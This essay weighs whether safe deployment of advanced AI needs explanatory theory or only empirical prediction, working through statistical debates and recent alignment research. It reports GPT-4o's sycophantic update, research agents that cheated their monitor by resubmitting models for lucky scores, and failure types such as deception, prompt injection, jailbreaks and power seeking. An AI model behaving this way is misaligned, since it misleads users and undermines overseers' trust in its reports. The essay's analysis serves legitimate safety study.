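# Does safe deployment of advanced AI require explanatory theory, or only reliable empirical prediction?

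## What is the difference between predicting a system and explaining it?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) judge whether a new system is safe to release largely by testing it, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how much such tests can establish. On one view, a developer may release a system once forecasts of its behaviour have been accurate enough, often enough, even if nobody can explain that behaviour. On the other view, the most dangerous situations cannot be tested beforehand, so forecasting how a system will behave in them requires understanding what causes its behaviour. Statisticians had a similar argument in 2001, and much of what they worked out still applies.

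OpenAI met a fairly mild form of the problem in April 2025, when it had to decide whether to give everyone an update to GPT-4o, a language model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and the company compared their reactions with other users'. However, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test in its release process for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users by flattering or agreeing with them, and it released the update on the basis of the positive results. Within days it was clear that the new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged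 them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

Before the release, OpenAI had an *empirical prediction*, a forecast of behaviour based on observed regularities that makes no claim about their causes. It expected other people to like the model because the people who tried it did. Afterwards, the company offered the beginnings of an *explanatory theory*, an account of the causes of behaviour that says what would happen if conditions changed. Its early assessment was that several changes to the training had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, and together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, removing the thumbs-up reward should make the model less sycophantic, and increasing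 it should make the model more so, even with users nobody has yet observed. Good test scores do not imply either result. However, OpenAI developed this account after the fact to explain a single event, so it was still a hypothesis rather than an established theory.

A *regime* is a range of conditions (capability, autonomy, opportunity, kind of input) within which a system's behaviour follows the same pattern. A brief trial by a few users may be one regime, and months of use by people seeking personal advice may be another. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which a developer trained or tested a system and the cases it meets later. Shifts are common, and many are harmless because the system stays within the same regime. The troublesome case is an *untested regime*, a range of conditions that the system will meet in use but that nobody could reproduce safely or faithfully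 beforehand. The sycophancy episode does not qualify, because OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, and promised afterwards that it would. A better example is a system with real control over a bank's payments and a real chance to abuse it, since a faithful test would carry the same risk as actual use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that tests before deployment had missed, and that test conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use.

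### Four grades of knowledge

"Prediction" and "explanation" are coarse labels, and it helps to divide them further. The lowest level is the *fitted trend*, a curve that someone chooses because it matches past measurements and then extends to new cases. *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (Efron, 2020) fits a cubic curve to data from 164 male doctors who took a cholesterol-lowering drug. The curve relates the share of the intended dose that each man took to the fall in his cholesterol. It gives a reasonable estimate for another man like them, but it doesn't explain why the drug works, and the data don't support extending it to a double dose.

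A *general empirical law* describes a regularity that has held under many different conditions, but it doesn't explain why the regularity holds. Newton's law of gravitation applies to both falling apples and planets, but it doesn't explain how bodies pull on each other across empty space, an idea Newton himself found hard to believe.

A *causal mechanism* consists of the parts of a system and the steps by which they produce an outcome. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes the mechanism behind smog in Los Angeles. Exhaust from the morning commute collects under an inversion layer, sunlight drives a chain of reactions, and ozone appears two to three hours later. Someone who knows this can reason sensibly about the city's smog if there were no cars, even though no one has measured that case.

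A *proof*, finally, derives a guarantee from stated premises. Breiman cites a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik about support vector machines, a kind of classifier that separates two classes of cases with a boundary. The training cases lying closest to the boundary, which fix its position, are the support vectors. Where a clean boundary exists, the expected error on new cases is at most

expected number of support vectors ÷ (N − 1),

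where N is the number of training cases. With 1,001 training cases and an average of 50 support vectors, the classifier will on average misjudge no more than 5 per cent of new cases. No experiment can overturn that. But one of the premises is that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and once the distribution shifts the guarantee lapses. So it would be a mistake to read the four grades as steps towards safety. A rough mechanism can cover conditions that a rigorous proof leaves out.

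### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman gave up academic probability theory, spent thirteen years as a consultant, and joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. He was puzzled that so many journal articles began by assuming a formula that had generated the data, whereas his clients had paid him to solve problems such as determining whether a compound contained chlorine or predicting whether the next day's air would be dangerous.

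He pictured the world as a black box. Inputs x go in, nature does something to them, and responses y come out. In what he called the data modelling culture, a statistician fills the box with an assumed formula, for instance

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + noise,

estimates the coefficients b from the data and reads them as information about nature. The usual check is whether the formula fits the data at hand. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the analyst treats the inside of the box as unknown and looks for any procedure that turns x into a good guess at y, such as a decision tree or a neural network. The check is predictive accuracy, ideally on cases that the analyst held back. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in the data modelling culture and 2 per cent in the algorithmic one, many of them working in other fields. These were his own estimates, and he cited no survey for them. Efron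 replied that around Stanford, at least, the prediction culture was a lot bigger than 2 per cent.

Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from an assumed formula are about the formula, and may be wrong about nature if the formula imitates it badly. The standard checks often fail to reveal this. When he simulated a problem in seven dimensions with a known amount of curvature, the usual tests accepted a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Many different formulas may also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and many of them will typically come within 1 per cent of the lowest error while implying that different variables matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime.

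He found the same effect in the kind of model he favored. He trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on the test cases. This should worry even people who care only about prediction, because models that perform equally well on every available test may perform differently elsewhere. Machine learning researchers now call this underspecification.

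Breiman's most telling applied example uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that every patient survives would be wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Breiman compared logistic regression, the standard data model for yes-or-no outcomes, with his own random forest, which grows many decision trees on random variations of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote. He fitted each method to a random nine-tenths of the patients, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this 100 times. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time and the forest 12.3 per cent.

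The two methods also differed on which variables were important to the disease. By the size of their coefficients, variables 7 and 11 mattered most in the regression, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than predicting that every patient survives. For the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among cases that the trees had not seen and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3 per cent, and using both did no better because they are highly correlated. Efron and Persi Diaconis had earlier reanalysed 500 random resamples of these data and found that none of the four variables in the original analysis was selected in more than 60 per cent of them, so they warned readers not to take the list too seriously. Breiman explained that when 12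 enters a model, 17 tends to drop out, and vice versa.

He concluded that better prediction brings more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. The example supports this as far as one small data set can, because a model that barely beats guessing the same outcome for every patient is a poor guide to the mechanism. But the shuffling measures how heavily the forest relies on variable 12, not whether changing variable 12 in a patient would save that patient's life. The error rates could be the same whether one of the two variables causes death and the other is a symptom, or both are symptoms.

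### The replies of Cox and Efron

David Cox, whose model for survival times Breiman had listed among the overused defaults, responded in a comment published with Breiman's paper. He thought its picture of mainstream statistics was partly a caricature, but had enough truth in it to be worthwhile. Cox preferred to start from a question or a scientific hypothesis, while Breiman seemed to start from data. Cox also thought that giving up on underlying processes meant rejecting the basis of much scientific progress.

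Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box is sometimes better than an attempt at explanation when the new situations directly resemble the old ones. He suggested real-time flood forecasting and short-term economic forecasting as likely examples. But he pointed out that much prediction concerns questions that the available data address only indirectly, such as how the British epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (the human form of mad cow disease) would develop, or how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors cut the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. Cox thought such forecasts become more and more tentative without some understanding of the process and links to other sources of information.

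Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and wrote, "I agree." He thought that when policymakers must act and have too little data to predict from, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. He disagreed with Cox about whether statisticians should use only data models, though Cox had not quite said that they should. So the best-known advocate of prediction readily conceded the point that matters most for safety, and readers who cite the paper as a general justification for black boxes tend to leave this out.

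Efron objected that prediction by itself is only occasionally enough. A post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease, and most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. Efron also distrusted the margins by which new methods beat old ones. He argued that new methods always look better, partly because their inventors choose favourable examples and put less effort into tuning the old standard, and that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones.

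Breiman replied that science moves from simple to complex models. Nobody studies the cosmos with Newton's equations just because they are easier to read than Einstein's. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. That order is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but in a safety decision that understanding may come after the release, as it did at OpenAI.

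### How a false model can predict better than the true one

Breiman and his critics argued mostly from experience. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) later defined the distinction more precisely. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal explanations, while predictive modelling applies a model or algorithm to data to predict new or future observations. The two aims require different choices from the start. Someone explaining a wine's quality will include the barrel it aged in, but someone predicting the quality while the grapes are still on the vine cannot, because the wine hasn't been made yet.

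The choices differ even when both people have the same data, because the two aims treat error differently. Take a new case with inputs x, a true response Y, and a model's prediction f̂(x). For squared errors, the expected prediction error (EPE) splits into three parts:

EPE = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x)).

Var(Y) is the variance that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction if it were refit to many fresh samples, and it comes from giving the model the wrong form. Var(f̂(x)) is the estimation variance, which is how much predictions vary from sample to sample because each sample is finite. Someone trying to explain a system tries to eliminate bias, since a biased model misrepresents the theory, while someone trying to predict it cares only about the total error and will accept some bias if that reduces estimation variance by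 more.

Shmueli proves the point for linear regression, and a small invented example shows how it works. Suppose an AI system's error score, measured from its average, really does follow

y = 5x₁ + 2x₂ + noise,

where x₁ is the length of a task and x₂ the number of tools that the system may use, both in units above or below the usual value. The noise has variance 100. A developer runs eight tests, two for each combination of x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = ±1. One analyst fits the true form and estimates both coefficients. Another leaves out x₂, though everybody knows that tools matter.

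With eight such tests, each estimated coefficient has variance 100/8 = 12.5. For a new task with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the true form has no bias, but its two coefficients add a variance of 25. The false form has a variance of only 12.5, plus a squared bias of 2² = 4. Adding the noise variance of 100 gives the false form an expected error of 116.5, against 125 for the true form. The table repeats the calculation for eighty tests, and for a task with x₂ = 5, far outside the range of the tests.

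| Number of tests | New task | True form: noise + bias² + estimation variance | False form: noise + bias² + estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | x₂ = 1 (as tested) | 100 + 0 + 25 = 125 | 100 + 4 + 12.5 = 116.5 |
| 80 | x₂ = 1 (as tested) | 100 + 0 + 2.5 = 102.5 | 100 + 4 + 1.25 = 105.25 |
| 80 | x₂ = 5 (untested) | 100 + 0 + 32.5 = 132.5 | 100 + 100 + 1.25 = 201.25 |
| 8 | x₂ = 5 (untested) | 100 + 0 + 325 = 425 | 100 + 100 + 12.5 = 212.5 |

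With eighty tests, the true form predicts better than the false one, but its lead on familiar tasks is under 3 per cent, which a developer could easily miss or dismiss. On the task with many tools, the false form's expected error is about 50 per cent larger than the true form's. Advocates of explanatory theory worry about this pattern, in which a model leaves out the factor that later matters most and still predicts almost as well in testing. The last row is less favourable to their view, because with only eight tests the true form's expected error is twice the false form's on the task where theory was supposed to help. This happens because knowing that tools matter is of little use when their effect has been measured so poorly. All four rows also assume that the straight-line relation still holds at x₂ = 5, which it might not in a new regime.

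According to Shmueli, leaving out a factor that truly affects the outcome improves prediction when the data are very noisy, when the factor's effect is small, when the predictors are highly correlated, and when the sample is small or the factor hardly varies within it. The last condition matters for safety testing because if every test gives a system about the same small opportunity to do harm, a forecasting model that ignores opportunity will look as good as any other, or better. Training data for AI systems are vast, but observations of serious failures are few, so the relevant sample for a safety decision may be closer to eight tests than eighty.

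Shmueli treats explanation and prediction as two dimensions rather than as rivals, so any model has some amount of each. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly put the Earth at the centre of everything, but it still guided ships. Breiman's ozone project shows that knowing the mechanism is not enough by itself to produce a usable forecast. He knew how the smog formed and had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables, but his next-day forecasts raised too many false alarms, and he called the project a failure.

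### Seeing and intervening

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, thinks the 2001 debate drew the wrong distinction. He first took Breiman to be separating descriptions of data from models of how nature produces them. When he reread Breiman's paper for *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), he decided that both cultures only describe data. The difference is that people can read a regression equation but not a random forest. The equation at least has the potential for a causal interpretation, but neither shows what would happen if somebody intervened.

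Pearl's notation makes the difference exact. Here p(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where x is observed, and p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to set x. Suppose the roads of Los Angeles are emptiest on stormy days, when the wind also disperses the fumes. An algorithm that has learned to associate empty roads with clean air will predict well on stormy days, but it will not show how clean the air would be if the city banned cars on a still, hot morning. That requires p(ozone | do(no cars)), which the records of stormy days do not contain.

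Breiman's real data had a related gap. By his account, traffic on the basin's roads varied by only a few per cent from one weekday to the next, so seven years of readings contained almost no information about what happens when many people stay at home. The forecasts were meant for issuing alerts, and at the highest alert level the authorities told government workers not to drive. If the forecasts had been good enough to act on, acting on them would have changed the traffic patterns they relied on. Similarly, an AI developer who gives a system more freedom because it has behaved well so far changes the conditions behind the forecast of its behavior.

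Pearl arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if we do this), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this case if we had acted differently). His central claim is that nobody can answer a question on one rung using only information from lower rungs. Answering a policy question therefore requires either experiments or assumptions about what experiments would show. But once researchers have used a causal model to decide which quantity to estimate, he writes, an uninterpretable algorithm can safely estimate it.

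His summary of Breiman, that one should pursue prediction for its own sake and forget about representing nature, seems too harsh. Breiman wanted information about the mechanism and thought accurate algorithms were the better way to get it. But he extracted only associational information, as with the shuffled hepatitis variables, so the main objection stands.

This point has less force for AI than for epidemics, because a developer can rerun a model many times, changing its instructions, tools or training and observing the effects of each intervention. OpenAI's A/B test was also an intervention, since the company changed the model for some users and compared the results. The test was a valid way to find out whether people liked the new model in the short run, but it still misled the company because it did not measure the dangerous part of the model's behaviour. Learning the effects of an intervention,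 the second rung of Pearl's causal ladder, under one set of conditions does not guarantee that the findings will hold under another.

In an exchange published with the essay, Ying Nian Wu, a statistician at Pearl's university, raised a friendly objection. Wu suggested that all models make predictions, and that a causal model is one that predicts for test data from a different distribution than the training data. Pearl answered that calling everything prediction hides what one most needs to know about a model, namely which questions it can answer and where its information came from. He also called it futile to try to transfer learning to new settings without experimental data, based on formal results about when causal knowledge can be transferred. The two do not seem to disagree much on substance. Wu's wording is useful for safety because it treats an intervention as a kind of distribution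 shift, and Pearl's reply is a useful warning that more of the same data will not necessarily help with that shift.

### New cases of the same kind, and of a different kind

Breiman wrote that the theory of algorithmic modelling makes one assumption, that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution, and his standard of success depends on it. In 2020 Efron likewise defined a prediction rule's true error as its error on a fresh draw from the distribution that produced the original data. One of his examples is a study of 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without, with activity readings for 6,033 genes. He divided the men at random into two halves, trained a random forest on one half and tested it on the other, where it got 50 of 51 men right. Over 100 such divisions, the most common result was two mistakes. This accuracy is impressive, and it is credible partly because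 random division makes the two halves alike apart from chance. But because the halves are alike, the result is little evidence of how accurate the forest would be for men at another hospital with another laboratory.

In *The Two Cultures* (Kass, 2021), his look back at the debate, the Carnegie Mellon statistician Robert Kass focuses on an assumption behind testing on held-back data. The assumption is that those data are statistically equivalent to the new data that matter. He finds it appropriate in many technological, business and policy settings but very strange in most scientific ones, where lasting results are those that different investigators confirm in different but closely related situations. A spam filter seems to fit his technological cases, but an AI system that will have more autonomy in use than it ever had in testing looks more like one of his scientific ones.

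Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac, remarked in his comment on Breiman's paper that accuracy on a test sample does not guarantee accuracy later, because things change. Breiman agreed, and said that the modeller should gather data in the new context and use them to rebuild the model. This works well for credit scoring, since a lender can survive a bad quarter while the new data come in. OpenAI did much the same when it watched the first days of use and withdrew its update. In an untested regime, by definition, nobody can safely collect those data in advance, and if the first failure is grave enough, there may be no chance to use them afterwards.

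Cox's alternative was to rely on an understanding of the process. He claimed only that forecasts become more tentative without it, not that they are reliable with it, and he offered no measure of how much understanding is enough. Breiman, Cox and Efron could each say what to do with new cases of the same kind, and Cox and Breiman had a rough idea of what to do with cases of a different kind, but none of them gave a way to tell in advance which kind a new case will be.

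## Does the success of scaling show that safety can do without theory?

Since 2001, the approach that Breiman defended has come to dominate artificial intelligence. Researchers train large neural networks and check how well they predict, mostly without studying how they work inside. The best-known account of why this succeeded is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Some people who work on AI safety argue that if capable systems came from experiment and computing power rather than from theory, safe systems probably will too.

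### What the bitter lesson is

Sutton gives an economic reason. The price of computation has fallen exponentially, but most researchers have worked as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is about the only way to improve a program. If the price halves every two years (a figure chosen for illustration), the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, and a program that can use all of it will probably overtake one that relies on its designers' knowledge.

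He gives four main cases. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not how people played. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, with programs that had learned to judge how promising a position was by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did much more computing. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but later abandoned these methods for deep neural networks.

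Vision is a slightly less clear example than the others. As Sutton notes, modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point of an image. This design builds in the human knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture and still be the same kind of object. The lesson is therefore one of degree, since a little well-chosen human knowledge can remain useful even after a great deal of scaling.

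It is also a lesson about design. Researchers build their own picture of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a method based on search or learning overtakes it. Sutton does not object to studying a trained system, and he does not mention safety. He even complains that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how the process of discovery works, which suggests that he values understanding. One passage gives sceptics of theory more support. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If that is true of trained networks as well, nobody should expect a short explanation of what they do, although an explanation could still be necessary.

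Language models are an awkward case for Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". They use enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from text that people wrote. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that these models also put in lots of human knowledge, and that systems learning from their own experience could overtake them. If he is right, safety results for language models may not apply to whatever replaces them.

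### The alchemy dispute

Machine learning researchers had already argued over whether their field needed more understanding. In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting a test-of-time award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences (Synced, 2017). According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a commentary on the debate, he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that work well in practice but that researchers understand very poorly.

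Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods, and even new tricks, is another important goal. Engineers have almost always built things before anyone had the theory, he argued, citing the telescope and the steam engine. He also thought that insisting on theory had once led the field to abandon neural networks. He compared using only the methods one understands to looking for lost car keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

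Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that he did not think the problem was one of theory, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that researchers could pass on their insights and newcomers would not mistake the field for magic. He was asking for causal mechanisms more than proofs, and LeCun's reply does not rule that out. Even if LeCun's history is right, it may not settle much about safety, because the understanding may come too late, as it may with Breiman's advice to aim for accuracy first.

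*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* makes a comparison more directly relevant to safety, between alchemy and cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. A cipher's designer has an opponent, and the cipher's resistance to every past attack is weak evidence that it will resist the next attacker. Experience alone was therefore a poor guide, and theory made a real difference. However, modern cryptography still relies on experience in places. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, rests on the assumption that nobody can factor very large numbers efficiently, and the main evidence for that is that many clever people have tried and failed.

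### From capability to safety

The argument that extends the bitter lesson to safety seldom appears in full. Its proponents seem to have something like this in mind:

1. Theory did little to make AI systems capable. Experiment, general methods and more computation did most of the work.
2. The methods that make AI systems safe are themselves machine learning methods, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests.
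3. Once researchers can measure a machine learning problem, repeated experiment makes progress on it, whether they are measuring skill or safety.
4. So safety will come from experiment and scale, and developers do not need an explanatory theory.

There is decent evidence that theory did little for AI capability. In the 1980s, many very able people treated computer vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, control theory and probabilistic models, and they did not solve it. Deep learning later did much better with methods that researchers struggle to explain even in hindsight, such as residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer.

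Morgan Rogers objected to this argument in a published reply. Theory shaped machine learning systems for decades, and automated learning then replaced it because it produced more capable systems. On this reading, the history shows that theory loses out when methods are judged only by capability, but not that it would lose out if they were also judged by safety. Rogers expects that building safety on theory might reduce capability somewhat, much as obeying privacy rules deprives a system of useful data, and that developers may have to accept this. Rogers also pointed out that some failures, including attacks on image classifiers, were known in theory before anyone encountered them in a real system, so theory has already contributed something to safety.

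The claim that safety methods are machine learning methods is mostly true of language models today. Developers shape a model's behaviour with further training on examples and human ratings. Limits on what a system may access are an important exception, but they do not weaken the argument much. Proponents add that new machine learning techniques periodically replace most earlier ones. Somebody who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still be in use, but could have built a dataset that was. This is a good reason to work on measurement, but a weaker reason to prefer experiment to theory, because experimental techniques can be replaced just as easily.

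*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) assumes that future systems with human-level or greater abilities will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, it seems right that lessons from current models are relevant to their successors, and that a safety method showing no sign of working now is unlikely to work later. But this only justifies dropping methods that fail on today's models. A method that works on them might still fail on a system with new abilities or opportunities, and the assumption of continuity can't be used to predict when.

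Proponents often claim less than the list above. One of them, answering Rogers, said that a usable theory would be much more watertight than experiment, but that nobody has produced one for deep learning, so success in safety looks unlikely too. This proponent therefore considered an engineering approach the better bet, even though it leaves more room for error, but granted that anyone who thinks iterative engineering will never ensure safety should work on theory despite the poor odds. Much therefore depends on whether experiment can show that a system is safe, and the history of chess programs provides little evidence about that.

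### Who keeps score?

In chess, "it works" has a precise meaning because the rules are fixed, every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the programmer wants the program to win. Losing does no harm, and a program can play millions of games against itself under the same rules it will face against a champion, so it never has to play under untested conditions. Success is slightly less clear-cut in speech and vision, but people can listen to a recording or look at a picture and say whether the machine got it right.

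Some safety questions can be measured with an agreed score. For example, a developer can count how often a model helps with plainly harmful requests. But there may be no agreed score for whether a model is honest about its reasons, or whether it would misuse a power it has never had. Even with a good score, safety depends on the worst failures more than on average performance. A chess program that loses one game in a thousand is excellent, but a system that empties a company's bank account one day in a thousand is unacceptable. Average performance improves with practice because failures are common enough to learn from, whereas the failures that matter most for safety may be too rare to learn from or too harmful to provoke on purpose.

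In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind divides rigour into three kinds. Conceptual rigour means clear basic concepts, such as a usable definition of intelligence. Epistemic rigour means sound scientific knowledge, which he judges by whether results are reproducible, predictable and explainable. Operational rigour means building systems that perform reliably, through testing, monitoring and robust design. In aeronautics, operational rigour keeps an aircraft within limits that engineers understand from theory. In AI, he writes, operational rigour "substitutes for" prior understanding.

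Nguyen also explains that the substitution works so well because AI developers can test and improve their systems as often as they can pay to. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a score, both measures a system and gives its developers something to improve directly. Doctors cannot run trials on patients in this way, for practical and ethical reasons, and physicists and traditional engineers rely on theory to guide their designs. Nguyen counts few cases in which theory has helped AI developers. Scaling laws let them forecast a model's final error before training it, though these are patterns fitted to data, and the mathematics of very wide networks predicts how the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) changes with model size.

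The loop also has known faults. Image classifiers have recognised cows much more reliably on grass than on a beach, because they had learned to use the background as a cue. Once a score becomes a target, a system can also learn to raise it in ways nobody wanted, and Nguyen gives sycophancy as an example.

Nguyen reverses the order of priority for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Unlike capability, alignment also concerns what a system must not do, and he thinks that for highly capable agents it depends critically on conceptual and epistemic rigour. It requires deciding which behaviour is unacceptable and knowing whether a system will keep its intended objectives outside its training conditions. He offers a philosophical analysis without experiments, and it does not rule out that better tests could be enough. He also remarks that medicine gets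 reliable results from partly understood treatments, which suggests that alignment may require only a modest amount of theory.

### Ten failures that machines could measure

The best recent evidence for the extension comes from researchers who automated the loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five separate research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, submitted its code to a monitor, trained a small language model for about half an hour and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The agents then shared their results and repeated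 the process.

For every benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score).

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.85 has closed 0.45 of the 0.6 gap, or 75 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. Using the geometric mean makes it harder to score well by fixing only the easy parts. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of only 43, and a method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero.

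| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it handles | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
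| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers where it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving up the truth to agree with a user | 26% |

The improvements also carried over to benchmarks that the agents had never seen, where the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The selected methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. This is real generalisation, and it required no theory of deception. However, the new tests were often similar to the ones the agents had worked on. For power seeking,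 the unseen benchmark consisted of other games from the same collection. Chen and colleagues also found that gains did not generalise when the agents optimised just one benchmark, so generalisation depended on having several different measures of the same failure.

The agents outperformed human researchers, but the conditions favoured the agents. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 researchers who each had at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers got one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it because some of those scores were lucky. Chen and colleagues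 acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the human ideas closed 20 per cent of the gap on average and the agents 85 per cent, yet the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came fairly close on the first try.

The agents also drew on human research. Giving them a researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference, but they had already read the human literature in every run. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Removing the literature review in one sycophancy run cut the share closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though Chen and colleagues call that result only suggestive. Against jailbreaks, the agents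 combined ordinary safety training with an edit to the internal direction that a model uses to represent refusal, which relies on a finding about the inside of networks. So the agents selected their methods by experiment, but some of the candidates came from human understanding.

The study's check on side effects was also weaker than the phrase "preserving general capability" suggests. It rejected a method only if a general skill fell by more than the margin of error, roughly 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. Instruction-following fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten together are harder to dismiss. If the tests were independent and a rise was as likely as a drop, chance would produce ten drops about once in a thousand times. The tests shared questions and some models, however, so they were not fully independent.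 Chen and colleagues report the drops in an appendix and say that the check rules out only a collapse in general skills.

They then tried using a weaker model to align a stronger one, which is closer to the real problem. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on this data closed 65 per cent of the gap with only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after the company's full alignment training. The result is impressive, but it has two limitations. The agent was optimising its score on the Petri audit, so the audit was no longer an independent test as it had been in the main study, and the comparison covers only the ten chosen failures.

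Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers have studied widely and that a released model might plausibly show. They acknowledge that their results are limited to what public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The benchmarks are stand-ins for misbehaviour in real use, the results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge, and nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide their cheating, and a future agent might. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, also reports brazen cheating. It found that the metrics often failed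 to capture the purpose of the task and that researchers who read the agents' long logs often misjudged what had happened.

The trouble gets worse when no benchmark can show whether an answer is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure will leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same ones. Suppose five studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All five will miss it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they share a single blind spot. The paper warns that an overall safety assessment can go wrong in this way even if no individual piece of evidence is false. The argument is mostly a forecast about future agents, but the arithmetic also applies to human researchers who share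 assumptions.

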